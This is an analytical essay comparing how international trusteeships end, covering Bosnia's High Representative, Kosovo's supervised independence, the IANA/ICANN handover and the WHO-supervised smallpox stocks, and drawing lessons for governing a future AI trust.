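The war in Bosnia killed about 100,000 people between 1992 and 1995. The Dayton Agreement ended it by joining two largely self-governing "entities" in one weak state. These were the Federation, where most people are Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims) or Croats, and Republika Srpska, where most people are Serbs. An annex created the High Representative to coordinate the civilian side of the peace, such as rebuilding and human rights. It made this official the final authority on what the annex meant but did not explicitly give them the power to impose laws or dismiss anyone.

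The Peace Implementation Council (PIC), a group of governments and international organisations, oversees the peace agreement. Its Steering Board includes the United States, Russia, Britain, Turkey, the EU and several of the EU's larger members. By late 1997 Bosnia's leaders could not agree even on a citizenship law. In Bonn that December, the PIC welcomed the High Representative's plan to interpret the annex more boldly. From then on, High Representatives could impose interim laws when Bosnian politicians failed to agree, and act against officials who broke the peace agreement.

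These "Bonn powers" did not amend the treaty, and no Bosnian parliament voted on them. A trustee with final authority to interpret its own mandate can expand it in the same way, so the founders of an AI trust should give that authority to someone else.

Within days the High Representative, Carlos Westendorp, imposed a citizenship law. Westendorp and later High Representatives also chose the country's flag, settled the design of its banknotes and created a state border police.

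### Dismissal without appeal

High Representatives dismissed an elected president of Republika Srpska in 1999 and the Croat member of the state presidency in 2001. On one day in November 1999, the High Representative and the international body running the elections removed 22 officials. The largest purge came on 30 June 2004, when High Representative Paddy Ashdown, a former British party leader, dismissed about 60 Bosnian Serb officials, including the speaker of Republika Srpska's parliament and its interior minister. He did so because Republika Srpska had failed to arrest people wanted for war crimes, above all its wartime leader, Radovan Karadžić.

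The officials had no hearing, and many were also barred from holding any public or party post. The US Supreme Court later required more protection for Lisa Cook, the Federal Reserve governor, who was entitled to hear the evidence against her and answer it.

Officials dismissed by a High Representative could not get the decision overturned in court. From 2000 Bosnia's Constitutional Court reviewed the laws that High Representatives imposed as if the parliament had passed them, but it did not review dismissals. In 2006 it held that Bosnia had denied two dismissed men an effective remedy. Christian Schwarz-Schilling, then High Representative, responded by forbidding Bosnian institutions to review such decisions. Some of the officials dismissed in 2004 applied to the European Court of Human Rights in 2004 and 2005. In October 2007 the court declined to hear their case because it had no jurisdiction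 over powers that came from the UN Security Council. Only a High Representative could lift a ban, and some did.

In 2005 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's group of constitutional lawyers, proposed that a panel of independent lawyers approve each dismissal in advance. Ashdown had good reason to act quickly, because the suspects had been free for years, but a panel could have read sixty files in a few weeks.

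### From a date to a list

In June 2006 the Steering Board decided to close the office in a year's time. Schwarz-Schilling, who had taken over from Ashdown that year, said that Bosnia must be fully sovereign: "That means I must step back." But a constitutional reform had fallen two votes short of its two-thirds majority, and in February 2007 the Board postponed the closure to June 2008. A year later it replaced the date with conditions, as Agence Europe's *International community no longer sets date but conditions for closure of Office* (2008) reported.

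The *Declaration by the Steering Board of the Peace Implementation Council* (2008) lists five objectives and two conditions, which diplomats call the "5+2 agenda".

| Requirement | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Divide state property between the state and lower levels of government | Not met |
| Settle who owns defence property | Not met |
| Complete the arbitration award for Brčko, a district that both entities claimed | Largely met, though an international supervisor still intervenes |
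| Make the state's finances sustainable | Partly met. A fiscal council has existed since 2008, but the entities still quarrel over tax revenue |
| Entrench the rule of law | Disputed. Bosnia had adopted all three measures that the Board named as proof by the end of 2008 |
| Sign a Stabilisation and Association Agreement, an early step towards joining the EU | Met in June 2008 |
| Receive a positive assessment from the Steering Board, based on full compliance with Dayton | Not met |

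The first objective concerns state property, which makes up about 53% of the country, including forests, pastures and rivers, according to *The functioning of democratic institutions in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (Németh and Hispán, 2025), a report to the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly. The Constitutional Court has held that this property belongs to the state, but Republika Srpska claims the part on its own territory.

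The fifth objective has become harder to meet since 2008. The Board named a war crimes strategy, a law on foreigners and asylum, and a justice reform strategy as the evidence it wanted. The *69th Report of the High Representative for Implementation of the Peace Agreement* (2026), from the Office of the High Representative (OHR), covers this objective mainly by describing other failures, such as missing laws on the state court and on the council that appoints judges. These are real problems, and three documents could not entrench the rule of law. But if the required evidence can change after the supervised country has supplied it, it is unclear when the objective has been met.

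### A certifier that relies on the trustee

The seventh requirement lets the Board refuse to close the office even if Bosnia meets the other six. "Full compliance" is also a high standard because Republika Srpska's leaders openly contest the treaty. The published conditions bind Bosnia, but the Board is free to rewrite them and close the office at any time.

The Board, as certifier, is less separate from OHR than it looks. The objectives came from OHR's own work plan, and the Board adopted them on the High Representative's recommendation. OHR also monitors progress towards its own closure. The Board's members can check OHR's reports through their embassies in Sarajevo, but most outsiders would have no similar way to check a report from an AI laboratory.

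The design also gives almost everybody under supervision a veto. A law on state property must pass both chambers of the state parliament. The upper chamber has five Bosniaks, five Croats and five Serbs, and cannot meet unless at least three of each attend. Three delegates from the same group can therefore stop the law, and with it the closure, by staying away. The Croat delegation stopped a session this way in November 2025, during a visit by Németh and Hispán.

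Some of those delegates may want the office to stay open. A Bosniak party that sees the High Representative as protection against secession has a reason to reject a property deal it could otherwise accept. Republika Srpska's ruling party wants the office closed, but it also wants the land. An AI trust that ended only when every major government had signed a treaty would have the same weakness, because any government that benefited from the trust could refuse to sign. OpenAI's old achievement conditions for AGI were also vague, but people who disliked them could not prevent the achievement by refusing to take part.

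### The Dodik case

High Representatives used the Bonn powers much less often from 2006 until Christian Schmidt, a former German minister, took office in August 2021. In 2022 Schmidt suspended a Republika Srpska law that claimed state property for the entity, and the Constitutional Court then struck it down. The entity's parliament responded in June 2023 with laws rejecting the authority of both the High Representative and the court. Schmidt annulled these laws and amended Bosnia's criminal code to make it a crime to defy the High Representative's decisions.

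Milorad Dodik, Republika Srpska's president, signed the annulled laws anyway. In February 2025 the state court sentenced him to a year in prison, later converted to a fine, and barred him from office for six years. An appeal failed, and the election commission removed him from the presidency in August. His party planned a referendum on whether to accept the decisions of "the unelected foreigner Christian Schmidt", then postponed it and entered the election for his successor. In October Republika Srpska's parliament repealed its disputed laws.

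Németh and Hispán took this as proof that Bosnia's institutions were resilient. When Republika Srpska threatened to prosecute its citizens who worked for the Bosnian state unless they resigned, reportedly only three left. Bosnian judges also heard evidence and an appeal before Dodik lost office, a process that none of the officials dismissed in 2004 received. But Schmidt himself had written the law that made it an offence to disobey him, and no elected parliament had voted for it.

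The court may not have been the main reason Republika Srpska backed down. The United States lifted its sanctions on Dodik's associates and then on Dodik himself that same October, and it says its change of policy influenced the retreat, according to Security Council Report's *Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026). Dodik still leads the ruling party, whose candidate narrowly won the presidency, and by April 2026 OHR thought his talk of secession was becoming more explicit again.

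### Who is the High Representative?

Dodik also argued that Schmidt had never lawfully held the post. The Steering Board chose him in May 2021 without a Security Council resolution, and Russia and China say that he needed one. Past practice gives them some support, since the Council had welcomed earlier appointments. Németh and Hispán answer that the Board makes the appointment and that the Council's support is not legally necessary, and they find the same view in the case law of the European Court of Human Rights.

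In July 2021 Russia and China proposed a Security Council resolution that would have backed Schmidt for one year and then closed the office. Only they voted for it, and the other thirteen members abstained. Németh and Hispán conclude that the Council did not consider the office illegitimate, but abstentions are weak evidence either way. Russia stopped taking part in the Steering Board that year, so the Board, as certifier, lost one of the governments whose agreement had made it credible to Serbs.

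In May 2026 Schmidt announced his resignation, citing "huge and unexpected" pressure from Washington (The Irish Times, *US threatens to reconsider role in Bosnia and Herzegovina*, 2026). The United States wanted the Italian diplomat Antonio Zanardi Landi to succeed him and EU countries wanted the Frenchman René Troccaz, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bosna Hersek'in "belirlenemeyen" yüksek temsilcisi ABD ve AB arasında görüş ayrılığına neden*. On 30 June the Board made Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, acting High Representative. Mavrak (2026), in *Schmidt odlazi, Amerikanac od 1. srpnja privremeno na čelu OHR-a*, reported that Crishock would serve until 14 July at the latest.

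Crishock was still acting High Representative in December. Federalna's *Ambasada Rusije u BiH* (2026) reported that after a meeting on 2 December he said the Board was still consulting on a successor, and that two days later Russia's embassy declared that Bosnia had no High Representative.

The Board had not decided to close or shrink the office, although more of its members were now saying they wanted to. Dnevnik.ba's *Europa i Amerika žele zatvaranje OHR-a* (2026) reports that the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, confirmed in July that the EU wanted it closed, as the United States did. Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026) describes an October proposal by Christopher Geidt, a member of Britain's House of Lords, for a last High Representative with one task and a deadline. But that same month most members of the Security Council backed the office with its powers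 intact.

The High Representative's office continues by default, so governments that all call it temporary can keep it open by disagreeing about who should run it. By contrast, the authority of the EU's peacekeeping force in Bosnia lapses after twelve months unless the Security Council renews it, and any permanent member, including Russia, could veto renewal. The Council has renewed it every year since 2004, most recently by a unanimous vote on 30 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews authorization of EU-led stabilization force in Bosnia* (2026). An expiry date evidently need not end a useful body, although the force has survived partly because Russia has chosen not to use its veto.

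### Does the trustee keep its ward unready?

Gerald Knaus and Felix Martin made the best-known case against the Bonn powers in "Travails of the European Raj", a 2003 article in the *Journal of Democracy*. They compared the High Representative to the British rulers of India, who also held power without answering to the people they governed and justified it by promising progress. Knaus and Martin argued that emergency powers had become a normal way of governing Bosnia, and that the High Representative's unlimited power over Bosnian politicians removed their reason to take responsibility.

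Suppose, with invented numbers, that a party leader would lose two points of support by voting for an unpopular compromise, and five if the talks failed and pensions went unpaid. The leader should compromise. Now suppose there is a 70% chance that the High Representative will impose the same compromise if the talks fail, in which case the leader loses no support. The leader would then lose only 1.5 points on average by refusing, so it is better to refuse and blame the High Representative. This holds whenever the chance of imposition is above 60%.

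A recent request fits this. In September 2025, twenty years after the Board first planned to leave, the Federation's elected prime minister formally asked the foreign-run OHR to change the legal ban on disposing of state property so that building projects could go ahead.

But two months later some members of the state parliament did propose a property law, and the Serb parties and the main Croat party rejected it. Asking OHR may have been the Federation prime minister's only chance of success. The argument from incentives assumes that deadlock hurts leaders, but a Republika Srpska leader who wants to prove that Bosnia cannot work may gain from an unpaid bill, and the High Representative did not create that motive.

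Knaus and Martin's argument also suggests that politicians should have become more responsible after 2006, when High Representatives used their powers less, but they mostly didn't. According to OHR, the state has adopted its budget on time only five times in 25 years, most recently for 2017. This is an imperfect test, because the constitution's vetoes stayed in place and everybody knew the powers could return. Still, a ward does not automatically become more capable when its trustee stops using power.

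Defenders of the office argue that closing it early would endanger the state. In *The political crisis in Bosnia and Herzegovina*, MacNaughtan, speaking for Britain, told the Security Council that the office's role was vital and legitimate. According to Dnevni avaz's *Šmit otkrio zašto je stvarno napustio BiH* (2026), Schmidt said that the Bonn powers had stopped separatist moves in Republika Srpska and that his successor must keep the powers until Bosnia's politicians showed they were willing to pass state laws. If Knaus and Martin are even partly right, the powers reduce that willingness, so Schmidt's condition could keep them in force indefinitely. Ferstl's *Bosnien bald ohne Schiedsrichter?* (2026) reports that Wolfgang Petritsch, a predecessor of Schmidt's who had himself dismissed elected officials, now questions the office altogether.

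In 2005 the Venice Commission suggested that the High Representative gradually give up the power to impose laws while Bosnia reformed its constitution so that parliament could pass them. Németh and Hispán repeated the idea twenty years later. The idea is sensible, but the reform needs the votes of parties that benefit from their vetoes.

An AI trust faces a similar danger. If a trustee's systems detected cyberattacks, drafted safety rules and settled disputes for governments, those governments would have little reason to train their own inspectors, and the trustee could truthfully report every year that they were not ready. The trustee could instead hand over tasks one at a time, starting with those where mistakes would do the least harm, and let governments live with their mistakes. It should also promise not to step back in merely because a government makes a bad decision.

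### Why Kosovo's certifier said yes

Kosovo, then a province of Serbia, came under UN administration in 1999 after NATO's bombing campaign. Most of its people were Albanians who wanted independence. Under the UN's policy of "standards before status", Kosovo had to make progress on eight standards, including the rule of law and freedom of movement, before anyone would discuss its future.

In March 2004 two days of riots, mostly by Albanians against Serbs, killed 19 people and drove about 4,000 from their homes. The standards had plainly not been met. But the Norwegian diplomat Kai Eide, whom the UN asked to review the policy, concluded that it was no longer tenable, and in 2005 he recommended starting talks on status despite uneven progress. Waiting had become more dangerous than deciding, so the UN may have been right, but it also risked teaching people that rioting could win them talks that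 were supposed to depend on meeting the standards.

Martti Ahtisaari, who had overseen Namibia's election, then designed a "supervised independence" for Kosovo, in which an International Civilian Representative could annul laws and remove officials, much like the High Representative in Bosnia. Russia blocked the plan in the Security Council, so Kosovo declared independence on its own in February 2008 and accepted the supervision anyway. A steering group of governments that had recognised Kosovo appointed the Dutch diplomat Pieter Feith as representative, and he hardly used his powers to overrule anyone. The group would also decide when Kosovo had carried out the plan.

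In January 2012 the group announced that supervision could end that year. Kosovo's parliament amended the constitution and passed the remaining laws, and on 10 September the group declared supervised independence over, after about four and a half years. Feith's office closed at the end of the year.

The two certifiers had similar power, but Kosovo's had an easier decision. Its members all wanted the new state to succeed and faced no rival candidates or hostile member. Kosovo's government wanted supervision to end and could find the votes for the required laws, whereas Bosnia's government cannot deliver the votes of Republika Srpska. The group also asked whether Kosovo had substantially carried out the plan, a much easier test to meet than Bosnia's "full compliance".

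Under that test, the group could overlook a large failure. Most Serbs in northern Kosovo still rejected the government in Pristina, and Feith's office had never had real authority there. Closing the office was fairly safe because NATO troops and an EU mission with its own judges and prosecutors stayed. The north remained unsettled, and in September 2023 armed Serbs killed a Kosovo police officer near Banjska.

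A lenient certifier can be tolerable when another body stays behind to deal with the consequences. In an AI trust, this might be a body that could still halt a dangerous model after the trustee left. NATO can send more soldiers to northern Kosovo, but a model's weights cannot be recalled once they have spread, so this body would have to keep physical control of something, such as the chips.

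## The handover of the internet's address system

US supervision of the internet's address system ended at midnight on 30 September 2016 because a contract ran out and nobody renewed it. The US government had originally promised to end its supervision by 30 September 2000. In Bosnia and Kosovo, by contrast, a committee of governments had to decide that supervision could end.

### What the government controlled

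The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) is a small technical office with three jobs. It keeps lists of the code numbers that programs need to communicate, such as 443, which marks secure web traffic. It gives large blocks of numeric addresses to five regional registries, which pass them on to internet providers. It also manages the root zone, the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .fr.

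A computer looking up a French website first queries a root server for the location of the .fr list, then queries that list for the site. Internet providers store the first answer for up to two days. If somebody deleted .fr from the root zone, French websites and email addresses would stop working for most people within about two days, even though the machines behind them were still running. Days after Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine asked the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the Californian nonprofit that runs IANA, to do this to Russia's domains. ICANN refused because it did not think it should punish countries.

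Until 2016, the US Commerce Department had final approval over changes to the root zone through its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). ICANN processed each request, NTIA checked that ICANN had followed the rules, and the company Verisign edited the file. NTIA described its role as clerical, with no room for judgement, in its *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal Assessment Report* (2016). Other governments were less comfortable with one country having final approval.

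Control of the root was also weaker than it looked, because nobody has to use this particular list. In January 1998 Jon Postel, the computer scientist who ran IANA, asked the operators of the root servers to copy the list from a machine under IANA's control instead of the government contractor's, and eight of them did. Postel called it a test and reversed it after a White House adviser objected, but the operators had shown that they could agree to take the list from a different source.

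### Sixteen years late

In July 1997 President Bill Clinton told the Commerce Department to privatise the system. The department's policy paper of June 1998 called for a new nonprofit to take over by 30 September 2000 at the latest, provided the nonprofit was stable by then. The University of Southern California, where Postel had worked, transferred IANA's key staff, intellectual property and computer access to the new nonprofit, ICANN.

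In 2000 NTIA hired ICANN to run IANA at no cost to the government. The target date for the handover, September 2000, passed without consequence because it appeared only in a policy statement and the government judged whether ICANN was ready. The contracts had binding expiry dates, but NTIA signed new contracts in 2001, 2003, 2006 and 2012.

In mid-2005 the US government announced that it would keep its "historic role" in authorising changes to the root zone. That August the Commerce Department, which had received thousands of letters against a proposed .xxx domain for pornography, asked ICANN to delay the domain. ICANN agreed, and did not approve it until 2011. At a UN summit in Tunis in November 2005, many governments, including those of the EU, pressed for a more international arrangement. The United States refused, and the summit created a discussion forum instead.

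In June 2013, Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance made it harder for the United States to present itself as the internet's neutral caretaker, though the spying had little to do with IANA, since control of the root zone does not let anyone read email. That October, the heads of ICANN and the other main technical bodies met in Montevideo and called for faster globalization of IANA. *U.S. Plans to Relinquish IANA Contract in 2015* (2014), by the Internet Commerce Association, a trade group for domain name owners, predicted that the events that began there would dominate ICANN's next meeting.

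### Naming a successor

On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it intended to leave, and asked ICANN to organise the drafting of a plan. The plan needed broad support and had to meet four conditions:

- support and enhance the "multistakeholder" model, in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments make policy together;
- keep the address system secure, stable and resilient;
- meet the needs of IANA's customers;
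- keep the internet open.

NTIA also ruled out any plan that replaced it with a government-led or intergovernmental body. This excluded the UN's telecommunications agency, which several governments would have preferred, and made the offer easier to defend at home. One of the reactions from Congress collected in ICANN (2014) was a demand that the contract "under no circumstances" go to a government. Because ICANN was the only body already doing the work, NTIA had in effect chosen its successor before anyone had written a plan.

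ICANN therefore had a conflict of interest, since it was organising the design of its own supervision. People who attended its meetings responded by asking for stronger controls over its board, and the group planning for domain names made its plan conditional on getting them. In 2015 the drafters wanted to make the community ICANN's sole legal member, which would have given it broad rights over the corporation under California law. ICANN's board objected, and the drafters settled for a "designator", which can appoint and remove directors but has fewer other rights.

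IANA's three groups of customers each wrote a plan. The regional address registries and the engineers who set internet standards kept their existing arrangements, under agreements that let them switch to another operator. The domain name group's plan called for ICANN to move the work to a separate subsidiary, so that the community could replace the operator without replacing ICANN. By NTIA's count, participants spent more than 26,000 working hours and held more than 600 meetings and calls in two years. The contract would have expired in September 2015, so NTIA extended it by a year.

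In June 2016 NTIA found that the plan met its conditions. Some of the wording was vague, such as "support and enhance", so a group of government agencies had broken it into detailed questions and answered them for each part of the plan. Outside experts on corporate governance reviewed the new controls on the board. NTIA was still deciding whether the conditions for its own exit had been met, as Sun Yat-sen's government was supposed to do in China. But NTIA wanted to leave, so the vague conditions did not delay its exit, and the danger was that it would accept a weak plan.

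### The night the contract lapsed

NTIA could have extended the contract for another three years, as opponents in Congress wanted. Mondaq's *US telecom agency stewardship transition plan for internet assigned numbers authority*, a legal note from that summer, described scepticism in Congress as the most likely remaining obstacle.

Since late 2014 Congress had forbidden NTIA to spend money on giving up its role, but the last ban covered only the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2016. Senator Ted Cruz tried to get a new ban into the bill to fund the government after that date, but congressional leaders left it out.

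In late September the attorneys general of Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas sued in federal court in Galveston, Texas, arguing that the government was giving away public property without Congress's approval and that ICANN might restrict speech. The Government Accountability Office had already advised Congress that the root zone was probably not government property. On 30 September the judge refused to halt the handover, and the contract expired that night.

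Because the contract expired on its own, opponents of the handover needed a new law or a court order within a few weeks to stop it, and they got neither. If NTIA had needed a law to leave, Cruz would only have had to block that law. Earlier IANA contracts also had expiry dates, but NTIA replaced each one with a new contract. The expiry date helped a trustee that had decided to leave do so over others' objections, but it would not have removed a trustee that wanted to stay.

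### Removing ICANN's board

The plan gave the power to remove ICANN's directors to a new association called the Empowered Community. Its five members, all bodies that already existed within ICANN, represent the managers of country domains such as .fr, the generic domain business (including its commercial and noncommercial users), the regional address registries, ordinary internet users and governments. The association can sue in California's courts without having to prove a loss of its own, the requirement that defeated Ethiopia and Liberia when they sued over South West Africa.

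ICANN has sixteen voting directors. A nominating committee picks eight, four of the five bodies pick seven, and the president gets the last seat automatically. The thresholds below come from NTIA's report and from BTW Media's *The Empowered Community That Is Not a Member*, which describes in detail how the powers have worked.

| Power | To get a hearing | To succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a budget or strategic plan | One body petitions and a second supports it | Four of the five bodies in favour, no more than one against |
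| Reject an ordinary bylaw change | The same | Three in favour, no more than one against |
| Approve a change to a "fundamental" bylaw | Three-quarters of the board proposes it | Three in favour, no more than one against |
| Remove a director whom one of the bodies picked | That body accepts a petition | Three-quarters of that body |
| Remove a director whom the nominating committee picked | One body petitions and a second supports it | Three in favour, no more than one against |
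| Recall the whole board except the president | One body petitions and two more support it | Four in favour, no more than one against |

The petitioners have to give reasons but don't have to prove neglect or misconduct, so directors can be removed at will, though the procedure is slow and gives them some protection. Under ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022), a director picked by one of the bodies must get the chance to respond at a public forum. If the vote fails, nobody can try again during that director's term, so opponents can lose their only chance by acting too early.

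Silence counts as abstention, so any two of the five bodies can block a recall of the board by not responding. The governments' committee works by consensus and would probably abstain on anything contentious, in which case the other four would all have to support the recall.

The drafters also planned for what would happen after a successful vote. If the community rejects a budget, a caretaker budget pays for essential work. If it recalls the board, an interim board serves while the usual bodies choose a new one. OpenAI's directors had made no comparable plans when they dismissed Altman.

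### Ten years of use

Nobody appears to have used these powers to remove a director or recall the board, but the community routinely uses its approval power. Digital Watch's *Empowered community's cross community forum on proposed fundamental bylaws amendments* covers its first forum on a bylaw change, held in June 2017. The community approved other changes in 2023 and July 2026. The 2026 changes concerned the timing of reviews of IANA and allowed stand-ins on the committee that monitors IANA. CADE's *ASO supports ICANN bylaw changes on IANA naming function reviews* (2026) reports that the address registries' body supported the 2026 changes after finding that they would not affect its work.

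In 2009 ICANN promised the United States regular outside reviews of its accountability, and in 2016 the drafters wrote those reviews into its bylaws to replace American oversight. The third review finished in May 2020. ICANN's board then kept postponing the fourth, and in May 2025 it deferred the review again while ICANN redesigned the whole review system. ALAC, ICANN's users' committee, asked the Empowered Community to challenge the decision. NRO's *Community Reconsideration Petition from ALAC to the Empowered Community Administration* (2025), a notice from the regional address registries, gave the community's other bodies 21 days to support the petition, and none did.

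In May 2026 the board approved a bylaw change that formally paused the reviews. ALAC's *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) calculates that the fourth review might not start for another 27 months or report before September 2029, nine years after the third. ALAC also accused ICANN of neglecting reviews in favour of selling new top-level domains, which bring in money.

ALAC's petition needed one other supporter by 8 June. The GNSO Council, which represents generic domains, met on a Sunday to discuss it. The internet providers shared the concern about delays but didn't want to undermine the half-finished redesign, according to the council's minutes (GNSO Council, 2026). The registries had supported a time-limited pause. The council voted 20 to none against the petition (GNSO Council, *Motion to Accept/Reject a Rejection Action Petition Initiated by At-Large Advisory Council*, 2026). The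 chair of the country-domain managers told ALAC the same day that they had also declined to support it (Reynoso, *ALAC's Rejection Action Permission*, 2026). The regional address registries asked their members for views and received none in favour (NRO, *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community*, 2026).

ALAC had hurt its own chances by filing on the last permitted day, which left the others a week. The default also worked against it, because the pause was an ordinary bylaw change and took effect when no other body voted against it. A change to a fundamental bylaw would have needed three bodies to vote for it. An AI trust should therefore put its inspection schedule among the rules that trustees cannot change without outside consent.

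These setbacks haven't turned everyone against the system. At a forum in Seville days later, Avri Doria, a veteran participant who had been involved in "several unsuccessful appeals", was still happy that the mechanisms existed (ICANN, 2026).

### Did insiders take over?

Critics argue that power passed from a government to the people who already ran ICANN. When NTIA announced its departure, the political scientist Milton Mueller warned that "like all organizations, ICANN wants to achieve autonomy" (quoted in CircleID's *US Gov Announces Intent to Transition DNS Functions*, 2014). He thought other forces in the internet community would have to keep it in check.

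Those forces consist mostly of people with the time to take part. Six hundred meetings in two years is nearly six a week, and few people can keep that up unless an employer pays them to. The companies that sell domain names have the most reason to pay. Their fees provide nearly all of ICANN's income, and they have guaranteed seats on the generic domains council. ALAC speaks for more than six billion users but has one vote, the same as the address registries. CircleID's *Who Is "the Community"?* asks how anyone came to hold authority in the community's name.

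The deal to sell .org was the critics' best example. In June 2019 ICANN lifted the price caps on .org, the domain that charities use, despite thousands of public comments opposing the change. In November an investment firm, Ethos Capital, agreed to buy the nonprofit that runs .org for about $1.1 billion. Fadi Chehadé, ICANN's chief executive during most of the handover, was advising Ethos. The address registries' body used the Empowered Community's right of inspection to ask for documents. Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal* reports that ICANN refused, arguing that the right covered only financial records and board minutes, which held nothing about the deal.

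ICANN's board blocked the sale in April 2020, two weeks after California's attorney general urged it to. ICANN is a Californian charity, so the attorney general supervises it, as with OpenAI. The attorney general, whom the 2016 plan had barely considered, probably did more to stop the sale than the powers the plan had created.

Even winning a formal case against ICANN may not help much. Its independent review panels can find that the board broke its bylaws, but applicants for new domains have won such cases without getting the domain, according to CircleID's *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation*.

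The critics are right that insiders control the removal powers, but the story of simple industry capture is less convincing, since all six noncommercial members of the generic domains council also voted against ALAC's petition. American oversight had not been much protection either. The governance experts who advised NTIA, quoted by Domain Mondo, thought someone could conceivably bribe ICANN's board, but pointed out that NTIA had no way to detect it. The board has so far had little opportunity to do serious harm through IANA, partly because the registries and engineers can take their business elsewhere without needing four votes out of five.

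### Why the United States could afford to leave

The handover went well. Websites kept working on 1 October because the same staff still processed requests on the same computers. Few institutions have left government control so smoothly, though the satellite consortium Intelsat had also become a private company in 2001.

ICANN had done the work for sixteen years, so its competence as the successor was already known. The knowledge and assets were also easy to transfer. Anyone can download the root zone file, whereas a laboratory keeps its best model's weights secret. If the successor to an AI trustee had never run the model, it would first have to operate it jointly with the trustee for years, and the trustee would have to allow this.

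The United States also gave up little usable power. Deleting a hostile country's domain would have pushed other governments to build a rival root, and network operators could have switched to it, so the United States would soon have lost that power. Giving up its oversight also helped the United States by weakening the case for a UN takeover. A trustee with decisive AI, by contrast, would be giving up a capability that grows more useful the longer the trustee keeps its lead.

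The United States kept much of its influence after the contract ended. It kept .gov and .mil, and its agencies still run three of the thirteen root servers. Its separate agreement with Verisign still limits the wholesale price of .com domains. ICANN remains subject to American courts and sanctions law, and the United States sits on ICANN's committee of governments. The government gave up less by leaving because it could still pass laws binding its successor, a power that trustees of a private AI company would not have once they left.

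An AI trust could easily copy one step of the handover. For about three months in 2016, ICANN and Verisign ran the new approval process, which didn't require NTIA's signature, alongside the old one and found no unexplained differences in the results. Any mistakes would have been easy to fix because NTIA was still in charge.

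## The last smallpox stocks and the experts who keep them

Two government laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, hold the last known stocks of the smallpox virus. In 1996 the member countries of the World Health Organization agreed that the laboratories should destroy them, but in December 2026 both still had the virus. The internet handover went smoothly partly because many engineers outside the US government understood the address system. But almost nobody outside the two laboratories has worked with live smallpox virus since the 1980s, because the rules forbid it, so everyone else depends largely on the holders to learn whether the virus is still useful.

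### A deadline that kept moving

Smallpox killed up to 30% of the people who caught it. According to WHO's *Smallpox*, the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The last person to die of it was Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, who in 1978 caught a strain that researchers were studying in a laboratory one floor below her darkroom.

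By the mid-1980s governments had destroyed their known smallpox stocks or sent them to either the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta or a Soviet institute in Moscow. Russia later moved its collection to VECTOR, a Siberian research centre that had worked on biological weapons for the Soviet Union. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999) records that in 1986 a WHO committee recommended destroying the remaining stocks. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's members, set only two of the destruction dates that followed, those in 1999 and 2002.

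| Date for destruction | Where it came from | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 1993 | An expert committee, in 1990 | Scientists raised public health and research objections |
| 30 June 1995 | The same committee, in 1994 | WHO's Executive Board put off discussing the report |
| 30 June 1999 | The Assembly, in 1996, subject to a further vote | The Assembly allowed more research instead |
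| 2002 at the latest | The Assembly, in 1999 | Work on drugs and an animal model was unfinished, so the Assembly extended the permission and set no new date |
| 30 June 2010 | A proposal by African countries | The Assembly ordered a review of the research instead |
| None | The Assembly, in 2011, 2016 and 2019 | Members still favoured eventual destruction in 2011 but could not agree when, and new ways of building viruses from DNA then complicated the question |
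| None; review by 2029 | The Assembly, in 2024 | Members endorsed keeping the virus for research on smallpox and mpox, a related disease |

The Assembly's two dates had opposite defaults. The 1996 decision required another vote before anyone destroyed the virus, so it would survive if members did nothing. The 1999 decision let the laboratories keep it only until 2002. In December 2001 the experts reported that essential research would not be finished in time, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001), and the Assembly renewed the permission before it ran out. Under the World Health Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002), members would set a new date when research results "allow consensus to be reached". The Assembly had replaced a date with a condition, as happened in Bosnia, and consensus required the agreement of the two countries that held the virus, among others.

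The countries holding the smallpox virus once had little support for keeping it. When WHO surveyed its 191 members in 1998, 74 of the 79 that replied favoured destruction and one opposed it. A committee of nine experts was more divided in 1999, with five for destruction, two for a five-year delay and two for keeping the virus. The Independent's *World to be rid of smallpox 'by 2000'* reported in 1996 that the United States wanted to destroy the stocks sooner than most. The United States changed its mind in April 1999, after a report by its Institute of Medicine set out scientific reasons to keep the virus and officials grew more worried that other countries had secret stocks. By 2011, 27 countries backed the American position and only seven backed Iran's opposition, according to CPHI Online's *WHO Meeting Decides to Delay Smallpox Demolition*.

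WHO's influence over the American stock has since weakened. The United States completed its withdrawal from the organisation in January 2026 (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026), so it will have no vote at the next review unless it rejoins. It still let WHO inspect the Atlanta laboratory that spring, and WHO (2026) reported that the inspectors found nothing that needed immediate correction. But neither the inspectors nor the Assembly could force either government to destroy its stock.

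### Who judges whether the virus is needed

An advisory committee has overseen all research with the live virus since 1999. The two laboratories propose studies, the committee assesses them, and WHO's staff approve them. The committee also reports every year to the Assembly, where most delegates are health officials and diplomats who cannot easily dispute a claim about virology.

WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) describes how, in 2018, the committee considered the need for live virus separately for each purpose. Most members saw no need for it in vaccine development beyond the studies already approved. The committee was divided on diagnostic tests. Most members still wanted live virus for developing antiviral drugs, because regulators had approved only one, tecovirimat, and they thought it prudent to have a second that worked differently.

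American regulators approved such a drug, brincidofovir, in 2021. In November 2024, the committee still recommended that both laboratories continue developing drugs. It noted that a few patients who needed long treatment had developed resistance to tecovirimat, according to WHO's *Progress reports* (2025). Resistance and brincidofovir's serious side effects are good reasons to want more drugs. But nobody had said in advance how many drugs would be enough, so meeting the 2018 goal did not bring the end any closer.

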